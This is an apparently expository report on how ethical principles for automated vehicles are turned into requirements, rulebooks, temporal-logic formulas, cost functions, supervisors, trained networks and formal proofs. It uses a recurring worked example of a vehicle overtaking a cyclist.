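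A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, examines the whole set of rules. It can find rules that fail to prevent a listed harm, and rules so strict that the system can't do its job. The care robot's rules were too strict because they required the person to agree to a call. An unconscious person cannot agree, so the robot would never have summoned help for them. To fix the rule, the developers had to give the robot a new ability to check whether the person responds.

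The cyclist raises similar problems. Suppose the developer adds a rule that the vehicle must overtake within 60 seconds if traffic builds up behind it. At 18 km/h the cyclist covers 300 metres in that time, so the vehicle cannot obey both rules if the solid line continues for longer than that. She might also stop at the kerb to answer her phone. If the lane is too narrow for a lawful pass, the vehicle would wait behind her until she rode off. To avoid this, the perception system must distinguish a stopped cyclist from a slow one, and someone must decide whether the vehicle may cross the line to pass her.

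The tools find conflicts between rules, but people have to resolve them. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a patient whose new limits on consent take effect while a system is monitoring the patient's vital signs outdoors. The tool traces the conflict to the values behind the two rules, so the developer can see what kind of decision is needed. Consistent rules can still be bad. A set that allowed gaps of 50 centimetres could pass every check if nobody had listed close passing as a harm. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows that standard logic solvers can process SLEEC rules, but it still calls for an ethical review of the whole system.

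These published examples involve care robots, which often have minutes to act. A vehicle has fractions of a second, so the method is less proven for driving.

### Rulebooks

A rulebook ranks rules by importance, which helps when the vehicle has to break at least one of them. The method comes from the self-driving company nuTonomy. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that gives each possible outcome a number. Zero means the outcome fully complies, and higher numbers mean worse violations. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a more important rule that it violates less.

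For the cyclist, the developer could use three rules, leaving aside the danger from the oncoming car:

| Option | Shortfall from 1.5 m | Distance over the solid line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow pass (0.9 m) | 0.6 m | 0 | 0 |
| Wide pass (1.6 m) | 0 | 0.7 m | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 8 s or more |

If the policy ranks clearance first, not crossing the centre line second and avoiding delay last, waiting is the best option and the wide pass is second. Swapping the first two priorities leaves waiting best but puts the narrow pass second, so their order matters only when the vehicle cannot wait. When it can, ranking delay last protects the cyclist, which a reviewer could miss by seeing only that clearance ranks above the centre line.

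A rulebook may also leave two rules unranked. If the rules on clearance and the line both rank above delay but not above each other, waiting is still the best option, but neither way of passing ranks above the other. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a regulator could fix the important rankings and leave the rest to manufacturers. But two vehicles could then obey the same rulebook and treat a cyclist differently.

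Under a strict ranking that puts clearance above delay, the vehicle will wait twenty minutes to avoid a shortfall of one centimetre. The developer can avoid this by giving the two rules equal rank and adding their weighted violations. If one centimetre counts as much as one second, the vehicle waits 8 seconds for the cyclist, but takes the narrow pass once it expects to wait longer than 60 seconds. Choosing the weight is then an ethical decision, and someone should be answerable for it too.

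Censi and colleagues tried different rankings of driving rules in the planner of nuTonomy's research car. With clearance ranked first, the planned path around a stationary vehicle crossed the lane boundary to leave more room, but with lane keeping first, it stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle.

Another experiment gave the planner input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because this gave it more distance to brake. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic. The second rulebook therefore led to a faster impact, but one that was not the car's fault. A developer could defend that ranking, but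 would have trouble deriving it from the principle that "human life comes first".

They also suggest learning some thresholds, including the minimum clearance, from driving data, so that the car adapts to local habits. This would weaken any claim that the policy determines the clearance. If local drivers pass cyclists at one metre, the learned threshold may also be one metre, unless a higher-ranking rule prevents it.

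nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

### One requirement in temporal logic

Words such as "while it overtakes" leave room for argument, and temporal logic removes some of it. This is a notation for statements about what holds over time. The main part of the cyclist requirement looks like this:

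> **G ((o ∧ t ∧ ¬j) → d ≥ 1.5)**

- **G** ("globally") means that whatever follows in the brackets holds at every moment of the trip.
- **o** means that the vehicle is overtaking a cyclist.
- **t** means that it is in a town.
- **j** means that the junction exception applies.
- **∧** means "and", and **¬** means "not".
- **→** means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true too".
- **d** is the sideways gap in metres.

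The full requirement is that whenever the vehicle is overtaking a cyclist in a town and the junction exception doesn't apply, the gap must be at least 1.5 metres. A program can check this against a recorded trip. A related notation, signal temporal logic, can also be used to score how far the vehicle was from breaking the rule, or by how much it broke it. The 1.6-metre pass scores 0.1 and the 0.9-metre pass scores −0.6. The trip's overall score is its lowest score.

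The formula is exact only if each of its terms is defined exactly. Someone has to define when overtaking begins, and the perception system has to record whether the cyclist came up on the right while the vehicle was waiting. *From Specifications to Behavior* (2019) shows this problem in an international rule against overtaking on the right, which has an exception for congested traffic. Its model of the road did not include speeds, which were needed to determine whether traffic was congested. The rule keeps its exception, but someone has to define congestion separately, for example as all other vehicles driving below a certain speed.

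The formula is also too permissive, because a vehicle that hits the cyclist from behind without overtaking her still satisfies it. The developer therefore needs further formulas for following distance and collisions. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of traffic rules in such notation at the time.

### How a parameter can carry an ethical choice

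German law requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. The law does not specify what braking rate to assume for either vehicle. *SanDRA* (2025), which expresses this rule in temporal logic, needs parameters for the reaction time and each vehicle's braking rate.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017, gives a well-known formula of this kind. It assumes that the front vehicle brakes as hard as possible. The rear vehicle keeps accelerating during its reaction time and then brakes at a lower, dependable rate. If both start at speed v, the safe distance is:

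> **vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − v² / 2f**

Here ρ is the rear vehicle's reaction time, a is its acceleration during that time, b is its braking rate and f is the front vehicle's braking rate. Suppose both vehicles travel at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the rear vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, and the front vehicle brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear vehicle then brakes at 4 m/s², it covers 7.2 metres while reacting and 27.7 metres while braking. The front vehicle needs 12.1 metres to stop, so the safe distance is about 22.8 metres. If the rear vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 18.5 metres and the safe distance to 13.6 metres.

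The 9-metre difference between these results comes entirely from the assumed braking rate. If the developer assumes 6 m/s² and the vehicle manages only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it hits the stopped vehicle ahead at about 31 km/h. People in a car would probably survive that, but a motorcyclist might not. Assuming 4 m/s² makes this crash less likely, but the longer gap means that fewer vehicles get through each green light, and other drivers may cut into it.

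The value of b also affects passengers. With the 2.4 m/s² that the EU regulation assumes for standing or unbelted passengers when a car cuts in, the safe distance would be about 41 metres. All these distances are "safe" according to the formula. The principle "Human life comes first" favours a longer distance but doesn't specify how long. A reviewer should therefore ask who chose b, and on what evidence.

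### May an injury model use age?

An injury model estimates how badly a collision would hurt someone, usually from the impact speed and the kind of road user. Older people are more likely to die than younger adults in an impact at the same speed, so a model that uses age is more accurate. The EU and German bans on weighting people by personal characteristics seem to rule out such a model, although the EU regulation's clause on vulnerability seems to support using one.

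On a strict reading, the model may not use age at all. Suppose a vehicle must hit one of two pedestrians at 30 km/h, and the model gives a 30-year-old a 5% chance of dying and a 75-year-old a 15% chance (illustrative figures). A planner that minimises expected deaths hits the younger person because of her age, even though the software never put a value on her life. On this reading, the ban is compatible with the duty to consider vulnerability if "vulnerable" refers to a kind of road user, such as a cyclist, who has no vehicle body around her. The German ethics commission's Rule 9 also supports the strict reading, because it forbids distinctions by physical constitution as well as age, and physical constitution would include fragility.

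On a permissive reading, the ban concerns the value of a life, so the software may still consider how badly a collision would hurt a fragile person. A model that ignores age underestimates the danger to older people, so the vehicle may drive too fast near them. German traffic law supports this reading for ordinary driving. Section 3(2a) of the Bundesministerium der Justiz text requires drivers to rule out any danger to children, older people and people who need help, especially by slowing down and being ready to brake. A vehicle can hardly give these people extra care if its software is never allowed to recognise them. A local branch of the German cycling club, ADFC (2022), says that drivers must leave 2 metres when overtaking a bicycle that a child is riding or being carried on, although the law's section on overtaking does not mention children.

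The permissive reading seems right for caution in ordinary traffic, and the strict one for a choice between people. A developer could write this as a requirement: an estimate of a person's age may slow the vehicle or widen its gap to that person, but it must never reduce the gap to anyone else, and the planner must ignore it when every option would hit someone. The second condition matters because moving away from a child on the right may bring the vehicle closer to an adult on the left. The third is harder to apply because a planner works with probabilities, so someone has to decide how likely a collision must be before it counts as unavoidable.

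The developer can also avoid estimating age by treating everyone as fragile. The vehicle would then leave every cyclist 2 metres and drive past every pedestrian as if she were 80. This removes the risk of mistaking a short adult for a child, but makes trips slower. Censi and colleagues' example harm rule avoids age by counting the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. Because it treats all bodies alike, it does not select the younger pedestrian to be hit because of her age, but it also ignores the older one's fragility.

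### When a vehicle may break a traffic rule

The cyclist requirement lets the vehicle cross a solid line to avoid a collision. Gerdes and Thornton defended this kind of exception in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). They proposed that a vehicle should give first priority to avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, second to avoiding other vehicles and third to avoiding objects, and that it should obey traffic law except where this conflicts with these duties. The vehicle may therefore cross the line if the cyclist falls in front of it and it cannot stop in time, but not to save 8 seconds. Bonnefon and colleagues drew much the same distinction between safety and efficiency.

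The account is harder to apply when the oncoming car is close. Under Gerdes and Thornton's priority order, the vehicle would risk hitting the car to spare the cyclist. A rulebook that ranks collisions by fault might keep the vehicle in its lane, because the cyclist fell into its path and the vehicle would be at fault in a head-on crash. Both orders permit some rule-breaking, but different people could be hurt.

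An exception that lets the vehicle break a traffic rule only to avoid a collision may be too narrow. If a parked van blocks a lane beside a solid line, the vehicle can wait safely for as long as the van stays there, so the exception never allows it to pass. Most human drivers would look carefully and go round. The developer could instead weigh traffic violations against delay and other harms, but then a long enough delay would justify breaking almost any rule.

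Others concern safety. An oncoming driver may rely on the solid line and not expect a vehicle to cross it. The vehicle's judgement that it must cross also depends on its perception. In the nuTonomy experiment, the planner reacted to vehicles that existed only in the data it was given, and a real perception error could likewise send a car across the line unnecessarily.

The exception also raises the question of who has the authority to make it. A human driver who crosses the line answers for one decision, but a developer that writes the exception into software makes that decision in advance for every vehicle it sells. Censi and colleagues argue that regulations, not engineers, should settle priorities about safety and liability after public debate. Without such regulations, a developer needs a basis in national traffic law for its exception.

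The exception is easier to defend if its conditions are narrow enough to check. The developer could require that braking within the lane would not prevent the collision, that more than one sensor has confirmed both the obstacle and the empty space, and that the vehicle records each crossing with the data that led to it. An assessor could then count how many of the recorded crossings met the conditions.

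## Building the requirements into the planner

A developer has four main ways to make the planner act on a requirement. It can include a penalty for breaking the requirement among the factors the planner weighs, set a limit that no path may cross, have separate software check the planner's output, or train a network to drive in line with the requirement. These designs differ in what they guarantee and in traceability, which means how well someone can follow a documented link from a principle to the code, the tests and the vehicle's record on the road.

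### Three settings for one cyclist

A cost function gives every possible path a number, and the planner takes the path with the lowest number. The developer therefore has to put risk and delay on one scale. The risks in this example are invented and are given in deaths per million such manoeuvres. The example leaves out traffic law, which in Germany forbids the narrow pass.

| Option | Cyclist | Vehicle's occupants | People in the oncoming car | Delay |
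|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow pass (0.9 m) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide pass (1.6 m) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 8 s |

Suppose everyone's risk counts equally and one second of delay counts as much as 0.5 millionths of risk. Waiting then scores 4.3, with 0.3 for the risks and 4 for the delay. The wide pass scores 8 and the narrow pass 10, so the vehicle chooses the lowest score and waits. If a second of delay counts as 1.0 instead, waiting rises to 8.3 and the vehicle takes the wide pass, which still scores 8. If the developer also counts the risk to people outside the vehicle at half, the vehicle takes the narrow pass, which scores 5, against 5.5 for the wide pass and 8.2 for waiting.

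The developer could claim to put human life first in all three cases. Even with the higher weight on delay, one death counts as much as a million seconds of delay, or more than eleven days, and the written principle doesn't specify a ratio that would contradict this. The halved weight looks worse, but the developer could point out that the EU regulation's clause on people outside the vehicle is about emergencies.

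Small changes in the settings can change the vehicle's behaviour. It stops waiting once the weight on each second of delay exceeds about 0.96, and when that weight is 1.0, it chooses the narrow pass if the weight on people outside the vehicle is below 0.6. An assessor can read these settings from the cost function but not from the policy alone, which is the main strength of this design. Its weakness is that a large enough gain in time can outweigh any risk. If the developer caps each person's risk at 5, the narrow pass is ruled out whatever the weights, but they still decide between the wide pass and waiting.

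### The Munich planner

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a complete planner that a group at the Technical University of Munich built around a cost function of this kind. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, and its code is public.

The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each would impose on every road user it has detected. It defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would cause. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go, with a spread around the most likely path. The harm is a number between 0 and 1, based on the chance of a serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the two steps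 are:

> **Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)**
>
> **H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))**

Here m is mass, v is speed, α is the angle between the two directions of travel, and H is the harm. The constants c₀ and c₁ come from American crash data, as does c_area, which depends on the part of the vehicle that is hit.

For example, suppose a 1,500-kilogram vehicle at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is riding at 18 km/h and weighs 90 kilograms with her bicycle. Her speed changes by about 30 km/h and the vehicle's by less than 2 km/h. In a head-on crash with an equally heavy car at the same speed, both cars change speed by 50 km/h. The formula therefore assigns almost all the harm of the first collision to the cyclist and divides the harm of the second equally between the two cars.

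The harm model has separate constants for people with and without a vehicle around them. It does not use age or gender, which fits the strict reading of the ban on weighting people by personal characteristics.

Geisslinger and colleagues turned four ethical principles into costs:

- The Bayes principle adds up everyone's risk and divides it by the number of road users.
- The equality principle takes the difference in risk between every pair of road users and averages these differences.
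- The maximin principle looks only at the greatest harm that any collision could cause, however unlikely that collision is.
- The responsibility principle discounts the risk of a road user who creates the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. The discount never reaches 100%, so the planner never ignores anyone completely.

The planner weights and combines these costs, then adds costs for discomfort and slow progress. A fifth principle, the maximum acceptable risk, works as a cap. The planner chooses among the paths that stay under the cap and meet the other conditions. If there are none, it leaves out comfort and progress and minimises the risk cost alone.

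The weights matter because an option can be slightly better under one principle and much better under another. With the invented figures, and with each of the three groups treated as one road user, the wide pass has a Bayes cost only 20% lower than the narrow pass but an equality cost 90% lower, because it spreads the risk almost evenly. A developer who gives equality a large weight will therefore accept much more danger in the wide pass than one who relies on the Bayes principle.

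### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Some come from recorded traffic, and others are deliberately dangerous. They compared the planner with a "selfish" version that minimised only the automated vehicle's own risk and with a standard planner that ignored risk. With all weights equal, the ethical version exposed people outside the vehicle, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to less risk than the selfish one did, while the vehicle's own risk stayed about the same.

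Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his doctoral dissertation, repeated the comparison with weights from a survey and also ran each of three principles alone. He added up the estimated harm from all simulated accidents:

| Version | Automated vehicle | Other road users | Of these, vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
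| No risk cost | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish version, the survey weights more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users and raised the harm to the automated vehicle by about 6%. This is decent evidence that an ethical term in a cost function can change who gets hurt. The evidence for combining several principles is weaker. The Bayes principle alone did almost as well for vulnerable road users and slightly better overall, so most of the benefit seems to come from counting other people's risk at all. Equality alone protected vulnerable road users best but led to much more harm in total. Maximin alone was nearly as bad as ignoring risk,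 probably because it leaves out the likelihood of a collision.

These totals don't predict what would happen on a real road. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and never braked for the automated vehicle, so a car behind could run into it. For the same reason, Geisslinger could not test the responsibility principle. The planner also allowed only for errors in predicting how other road users would move, not for errors in detecting them. There were few accidents, so a difference as small as 1.50 against 1.58 means little.

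Geisslinger also found that the selfish and ethical versions were hard to tell apart in a single scenario, because their paths differed only slightly. The effect on harm became clear only over many scenarios. An outsider watching from the roadside would have the same difficulty. The versions are easier to distinguish in the code, because the project's instructions, reproduced by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, list separate files for the "ethical", "ego" and "standard" weights. If a developer recorded which file each vehicle used, an assessor could directly link the policy to how the vehicle drove.

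### Where the weights come from

The weakest link in that chain is the justification for the numbers in the file. Geisslinger and colleagues did not recommend specific weights or a cap value. They used equal weights as an example and argued that the real values should come from social consensus.

For the dissertation, Geisslinger tried to find such values through an online survey of nine questions about how to distribute risk. After discarding people who had clicked through too quickly, Geisslinger had 247 participants. Their average weights were 53.5% for Bayes, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. About 80% of the participants were male, and most were in Germany and in their twenties. Geisslinger did not present the sample as representative. A bigger problem is that the participants' weights for maximin varied so widely that the average describes a compromise few of them had chosen.

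In one encouraging result from the survey, the three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 81% of the participants, whereas random answers would fit only about 7% of the time. This suggests that the model can represent many people's views, though it leaves open whose views should count.

But the survey's questions covered how to distribute risk among people, not how much risk is acceptable to save time. Geisslinger set the weights for speed, lane position and overall risk by experiment and kept them fixed. In the invented cyclist example, only the weight given to delay determines whether the vehicle waits or makes the wide pass. A developer could therefore adopt all the survey's weights and still make this choice without consulting anyone.

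The planner's principles have also drawn published criticism. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the planner in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise an objection from the debate that the planner takes some principles out of context and that they directly oppose one another in certain scenarios. Suryana and colleagues report a related complaint that ethical planners don't make clear why their designers chose particular principles or how they resolve conflicts. Both objections seem right. A weighted sum always produces an answer, so the software can run for years without anyone having to defend how it settles conflicts.

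Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticize the Munich planner for estimating everyone's risk from the automated vehicle's point of view. Other people can't predict the vehicle's next move as well as the planner can, because they don't have access to its plan. A cyclist, for example, can't see when the vehicle behind her is about to pull out. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner therefore also estimates how uncertain others are about the vehicle's path, and it averages the two risk estimates.

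In 683 simulated scenarios, this raised the vehicle's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk cost for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with a planner that used only the vehicle's own view. Considering only the other road users' view gave the worst overall result, because it put too much risk on the automated vehicle. The method also made the vehicle drive more assertively in some cases. It merged into a narrow gap between two cars when other drivers could predict its path well, but slowed down and merged behind them when they could not. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to assign the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of how people perceive an automated vehicle are still at an early stage. If a real vehicle overestimated how well a cyclist could predict its path, it might pass her too assertively.

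### Costs or constraints

A constraint rules out a path however well it scores. Gerdes and Thornton, who proposed making it a vehicle's first priority to avoid collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, compared cost functions and constraints with two kinds of ethical theory. Under consequentialism, an action is right or wrong because of its results, and a cost function scores paths in roughly that way. Under deontology, duties forbid some actions even when the results would be good, and a constraint works in much the same way. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a later paper by Thornton, Gerdes and colleagues, *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017), as an example of the deontological approach.

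The developer could make the 1.5-metre gap to the cyclist a constraint. The planner would then keep that gap however heavily it penalised delay, as long as a path that allowed it remained. This design is also easy to trace, since an assessor can find the figure in the code and compare it with the written requirement.

But its guarantee covers only what the planner predicts. Suppose the estimate of the gap has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 20 centimetres. For a 99% chance of leaving at least 1.5 metres, the planner has to aim for about 1.97 metres, and for a 99.9% chance, 2.12 metres. The developer must choose this percentage, which affects how often the vehicle waits.

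Like a driving action policy, a constraint can leave the planner with no permitted path. To avoid this, engineers often let the planner break the constraint but add a large penalty to any path that does. Other terms in the planner's cost function may outweigh that penalty, so the constraint is no longer absolute. An assessor should therefore ask which limits stay absolute and what the vehicle does when it cannot meet them.

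Another drawback is that a constraint only enforces the minimum. A gap of 1.51 metres satisfies it as well as one of 2.5 metres, so a planner that is also designed to save time may pass as close as the rule permits. A developer can avoid this by keeping the constraint and adding a penalty that falls as the gap grows.

The cap in the Munich planner shows how a constraint can help a cost function. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, the vehicle comes up behind a slow scooter on a country road with trucks approaching. Without a cap, it overtakes because the cost function penalises slow driving too heavily. With a cap of one in ten million, it stays behind, without a specific rule about scooters or clearance. This only works if the planner looks far enough ahead. It looked two seconds ahead in this test, and Geisslinger found that one second was too short to assess overtaking properly.

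A stricter cap did not always make driving safer. With the survey weights, total harm over the 2,000 scenarios fell from 15.21 without a cap to 12.00 with a cap of ten in a million, then rose to 12.73 with a cap of one in a million. Geisslinger explains that slowing or stopping can cause accidents when nobody else reacts. The cap also barely changed how the harm was divided between the vehicle and other road users, so a developer who wants to protect cyclists in particular still needs the right weights or a separate rule.

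### A supervisor over the planner

Some developers may prefer to leave the planner unchanged and check its output. A runtime monitor is software that checks planned or executed actions against requirements while the vehicle drives. If it can also reject a plan, it acts as a supervisor. A supervisor needs access to the proposed path but not to the planner's inner workings, so a developer could use one with an end-to-end model.

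The supervisor also needs the cyclist's position. If it gets this from the same perception system as the planner, it will approve a close pass whenever that system overestimates her distance from the vehicle. The supervisor can guarantee only that the vehicle won't carry out a plan that it has rejected. The vehicle still needs another plan, and braking behind the cyclist is safe only before the pass has begun.

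*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor designed for almost exactly this case. It is based on meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people concerned. The supervisor keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each of three people. A policymaker wants the vehicle to stay in its lane, a cyclist wants room and doesn't want a vehicle close behind her for long, and a driver wants to make progress. Each score stays at 1 until the vehicle crosses a limit, then falls. The driver's score, for example, falls when the vehicle has followed the cyclist closely for more than 10 seconds. If any score drops below 0.7, the planner has to search for a new path.

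The researchers tested this in one simulated overtaking scenario, not on a real vehicle. Without the supervisor, the vehicle stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The planner then reduced the penalty for entering the forbidden lane, and the vehicle overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds.

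This showed that a supervisor can change a planner's behaviour, but it is a questionable example of ethical driving because the vehicle broke a traffic rule after the driver became impatient. A developer who follows Bonnefon and colleagues on this point would need to ensure that the driver's score could not relax a traffic rule.

The scores are also too coarse for a clearance requirement, though different constants could fix this. At the experiment's settings, a vehicle 0.7 metres over the centre line would get about 0.87 from the policymaker. The cyclist's score starts to fall at a distance of 8 metres, so by the time the vehicle is beside her, a gap of 0.9 metres gets about 0.24 and one of 1.6 metres about 0.28. Both scores are far below 0.7, and the supervisor hardly distinguishes the dangerous pass from the safer one.

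With this design, though, an assessor can see from a log whose score triggered the change and when. The supervisor doesn't choose the new path, and the researchers leave to future work how a planner should weigh conflicting reasons. They also note that a fixed threshold cannot capture how a human driver judges whether it is safe to pass with oncoming traffic.

Their companion study, which ranked four ways of dealing with a cyclist, does compare paths. It adds a "balance function" to discourage developers from ignoring anyone. If the driver's weight is 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, the function multiplies every score by 0.487. If anyone's weight is zero, it reduces every score to zero. Developers can use it to spot lopsided weights, but as long as every weight is above zero, it doesn't change which path ranks first, because it multiplies all the paths' scores by the same number.

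SLEEC@run.time is a supervisor for rules in the "when, then, unless" format. De Sanctis and colleagues translate the rules into a model that can run while the system operates. The supervisor reads the system's sensor data, works out which rule applies, and sends the required action to the task planner, which must carry it out before anything it had already planned. Developers can add or remove rules without rewriting the rest of the system. Because each clause is already linked to a principle, the design is more traceable than a set of weights.

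De Sanctis and colleagues tested it in simulation and on a real care robot, and report that it enforced the rules with negligible delay. They did not test it on a vehicle, and one of its conditions would be hard for a vehicle to meet. The system should change its behaviour only in a stable state where a change is safe. A care robot reaches such a state between exercises, but a vehicle halfway past a cyclist doesn't reach one until it has finished the pass or dropped back. A vehicle's supervisor would therefore have to apply most of its rules before the manoeuvre starts.

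The supervisor also can't help in situations the rules don't cover. De Sanctis and colleagues describe a region of "ethics-disregarding" states, from which the system cannot return to acceptable behaviour. A system can end up there because it has no rules, because its rules are incomplete, or because it fails to follow them. A vehicle with a rule about cyclists but none about people on electric scooters could pass a scooter at 50 centimetres without triggering the supervisor.

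With either supervisor, a developer should count the interventions. If the supervisor intervenes for one in ten cyclists, the planner doesn't follow the policy, and the vehicle depends on a second system that may share the planner's errors.

### Training a network to follow the policy

In imitation learning, engineers train a network on recorded human driving until it produces similar paths. A developer can build in a principle by selecting the examples, such as by removing every pass within 1.5 metres of a cyclist. This doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the principle on streets unlike those in the recordings. The network may also learn the wrong pattern, such as leaving cyclists less room at night because the considerate drivers in the data drove mostly by day. And if the developer removes most examples from narrow streets because the passes there were too close, the network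 will have little to imitate in the places where cyclists most need it to wait. An assessor can trace the principle to the selection of data, but can't find it in a readable form inside the network.

Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with rewards. The network tries out actions, usually in simulation, and training strengthens those that earn the most. Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, observe that classical versions often lead to dangerous driving. For example, suppose the network gains 1 point for each second saved and loses 100,000 for killing a cyclist. At the invented risk of ten in a million, the narrow pass gains 8 points and loses 1 on average, so training favours it. Such a death would also occur only about once in 100,000 narrow passes, so it might never happen during training.

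For junctions, Leng and colleagues propose training additional networks to estimate risk and using those estimates together with the expected reward, so that risk isn't hidden in a single total. But they were aiming for safety in general, and a network that avoids crashes may still favour the vehicle's passengers over other people on the road.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, went further and trained a planner called EthicAR with an explicit penalty for ethical risk. They used the Munich planner's definition of risk and included the risk to all road users. Training maximises the reward for ordinary driving while keeping the expected total of ethical risk below a set limit, rather than subtracting the risk from the reward at a fixed rate. If the network exceeds the limit, the algorithm automatically raises the penalty, and it can lower it again once the network complies.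 Because dangerous events are rare, the training also replays high-risk situations more often than they would otherwise occur.

The developer therefore chooses a limit instead of guessing the right weight. But the limit applies to an average, which makes it much weaker than a cap on each manoeuvre. With the invented figures, suppose the limit were an average total risk of 5 per cyclist. A vehicle could still comply if it made the narrow pass, with its risk of 10, at almost half of all encounters and waited at the others. A cap of 5 on anyone's risk in each manoeuvre would rule out all of those passes.

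Li and Okhrin trained and tested EthicAR on recorded traffic that included pedestrians and cyclists. They report that it reduced ethical risk compared with other methods while maintaining driving performance. The system predicted the movements of other vehicles with a neural network, but for pedestrians and cyclists it used their actual recorded movements with some random error added. A planner on a real street would not have this information about where they are about to go, so the result is less convincing for the people EthicAR was meant to protect.

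They object to planners like the Munich one because these need careful tuning and rely on policies set in advance. Relying on such policies may be a disadvantage for an engineer who wants a vehicle to cope with varied traffic, but a developer who has to show that a vehicle follows a written policy needs one set in advance to show the assessor. With EthicAR, the developer can show the assessor the definition of risk, the limit and the training data, but can't point to a line in the trained network that sets the distance to a cyclist.

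The design still has one readable step. The network outputs a target speed and a target lateral position, and conventional software then works out a smooth path and steers the vehicle along it. A developer could check the target position against the 1.5-metre requirement and reject it if it would bring the vehicle too close to the cyclist.

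## Testing before release whether the policy changes decisions

A planner's code can contain an ethical term that never affects a decision, because other terms always outweigh it or because a hard limit has already ruled out the paths it would penalise. An assessor who reads the code may not notice this, so before release the developer can try to prove that the software always follows its ranking of principles, remove an ethical term and see whether decisions change, or change only a person's characteristics and compare the decisions. The developer also has to check whether the vehicle detects everyone equally well, since the planner cannot protect people the vehicle doesn't detect.

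### Proving that the software follows its ranking

An ordinary test runs the software in selected situations, while a model checker examines every situation that a model of the software can reach.

Suppose a decision module chooses among three plans for dealing with the cyclist. Each plan comes with a list of the principles it would violate, out of four: not hitting a person, not hitting a vehicle, leaving a cyclist at least 1.5 metres, and not crossing a solid line. A plan can violate any combination of these, so there are 16 possibilities per plan and 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 for all three. The model checker goes through all 4,096 and looks for a case in which the module chose a plan although a better one was available. If it finds one, it returns the steps that led there, so an engineer can replay the mistake. If it finds none, the developer has a proof that the module never makes this mistake,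 even for combinations no test driver would ever meet.

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) used a model checker to prove that whenever their software chose a plan that violated a principle, all the other available plans were worse. The software was a "rational agent", a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) explains how it worked in a case study on unmanned aircraft. A separate planning system proposed several plans and attached to each one any collision it might cause and any rule of the air it would break. The agent then ranked the plans using an ethical policy for that context.

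Such a proof is about the strongest evidence a developer could offer that a policy determines a module's choices. But it holds only "to the best of its beliefs", as Dennis and colleagues put it. If perception places the cyclist farther away than they are, a plan to pass too closely reaches the agent with no violation attached, and the agent may choose it while the proof remains valid. In a workshop talk, Fisher said that verifying the agent covers what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does. The developer therefore needs separate evidence of how often the information attached to the plans is wrong.

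According to Dennis and Fisher, the aircraft study also reserved ethical reasoning for exceptional circumstances and assumed that normal operation was ethical because the developer had tested or verified it separately. A car developer who copied this design would have a proof that covers emergencies but not the routine decisions its vehicles make many times a day, such as how to pass a cyclist.

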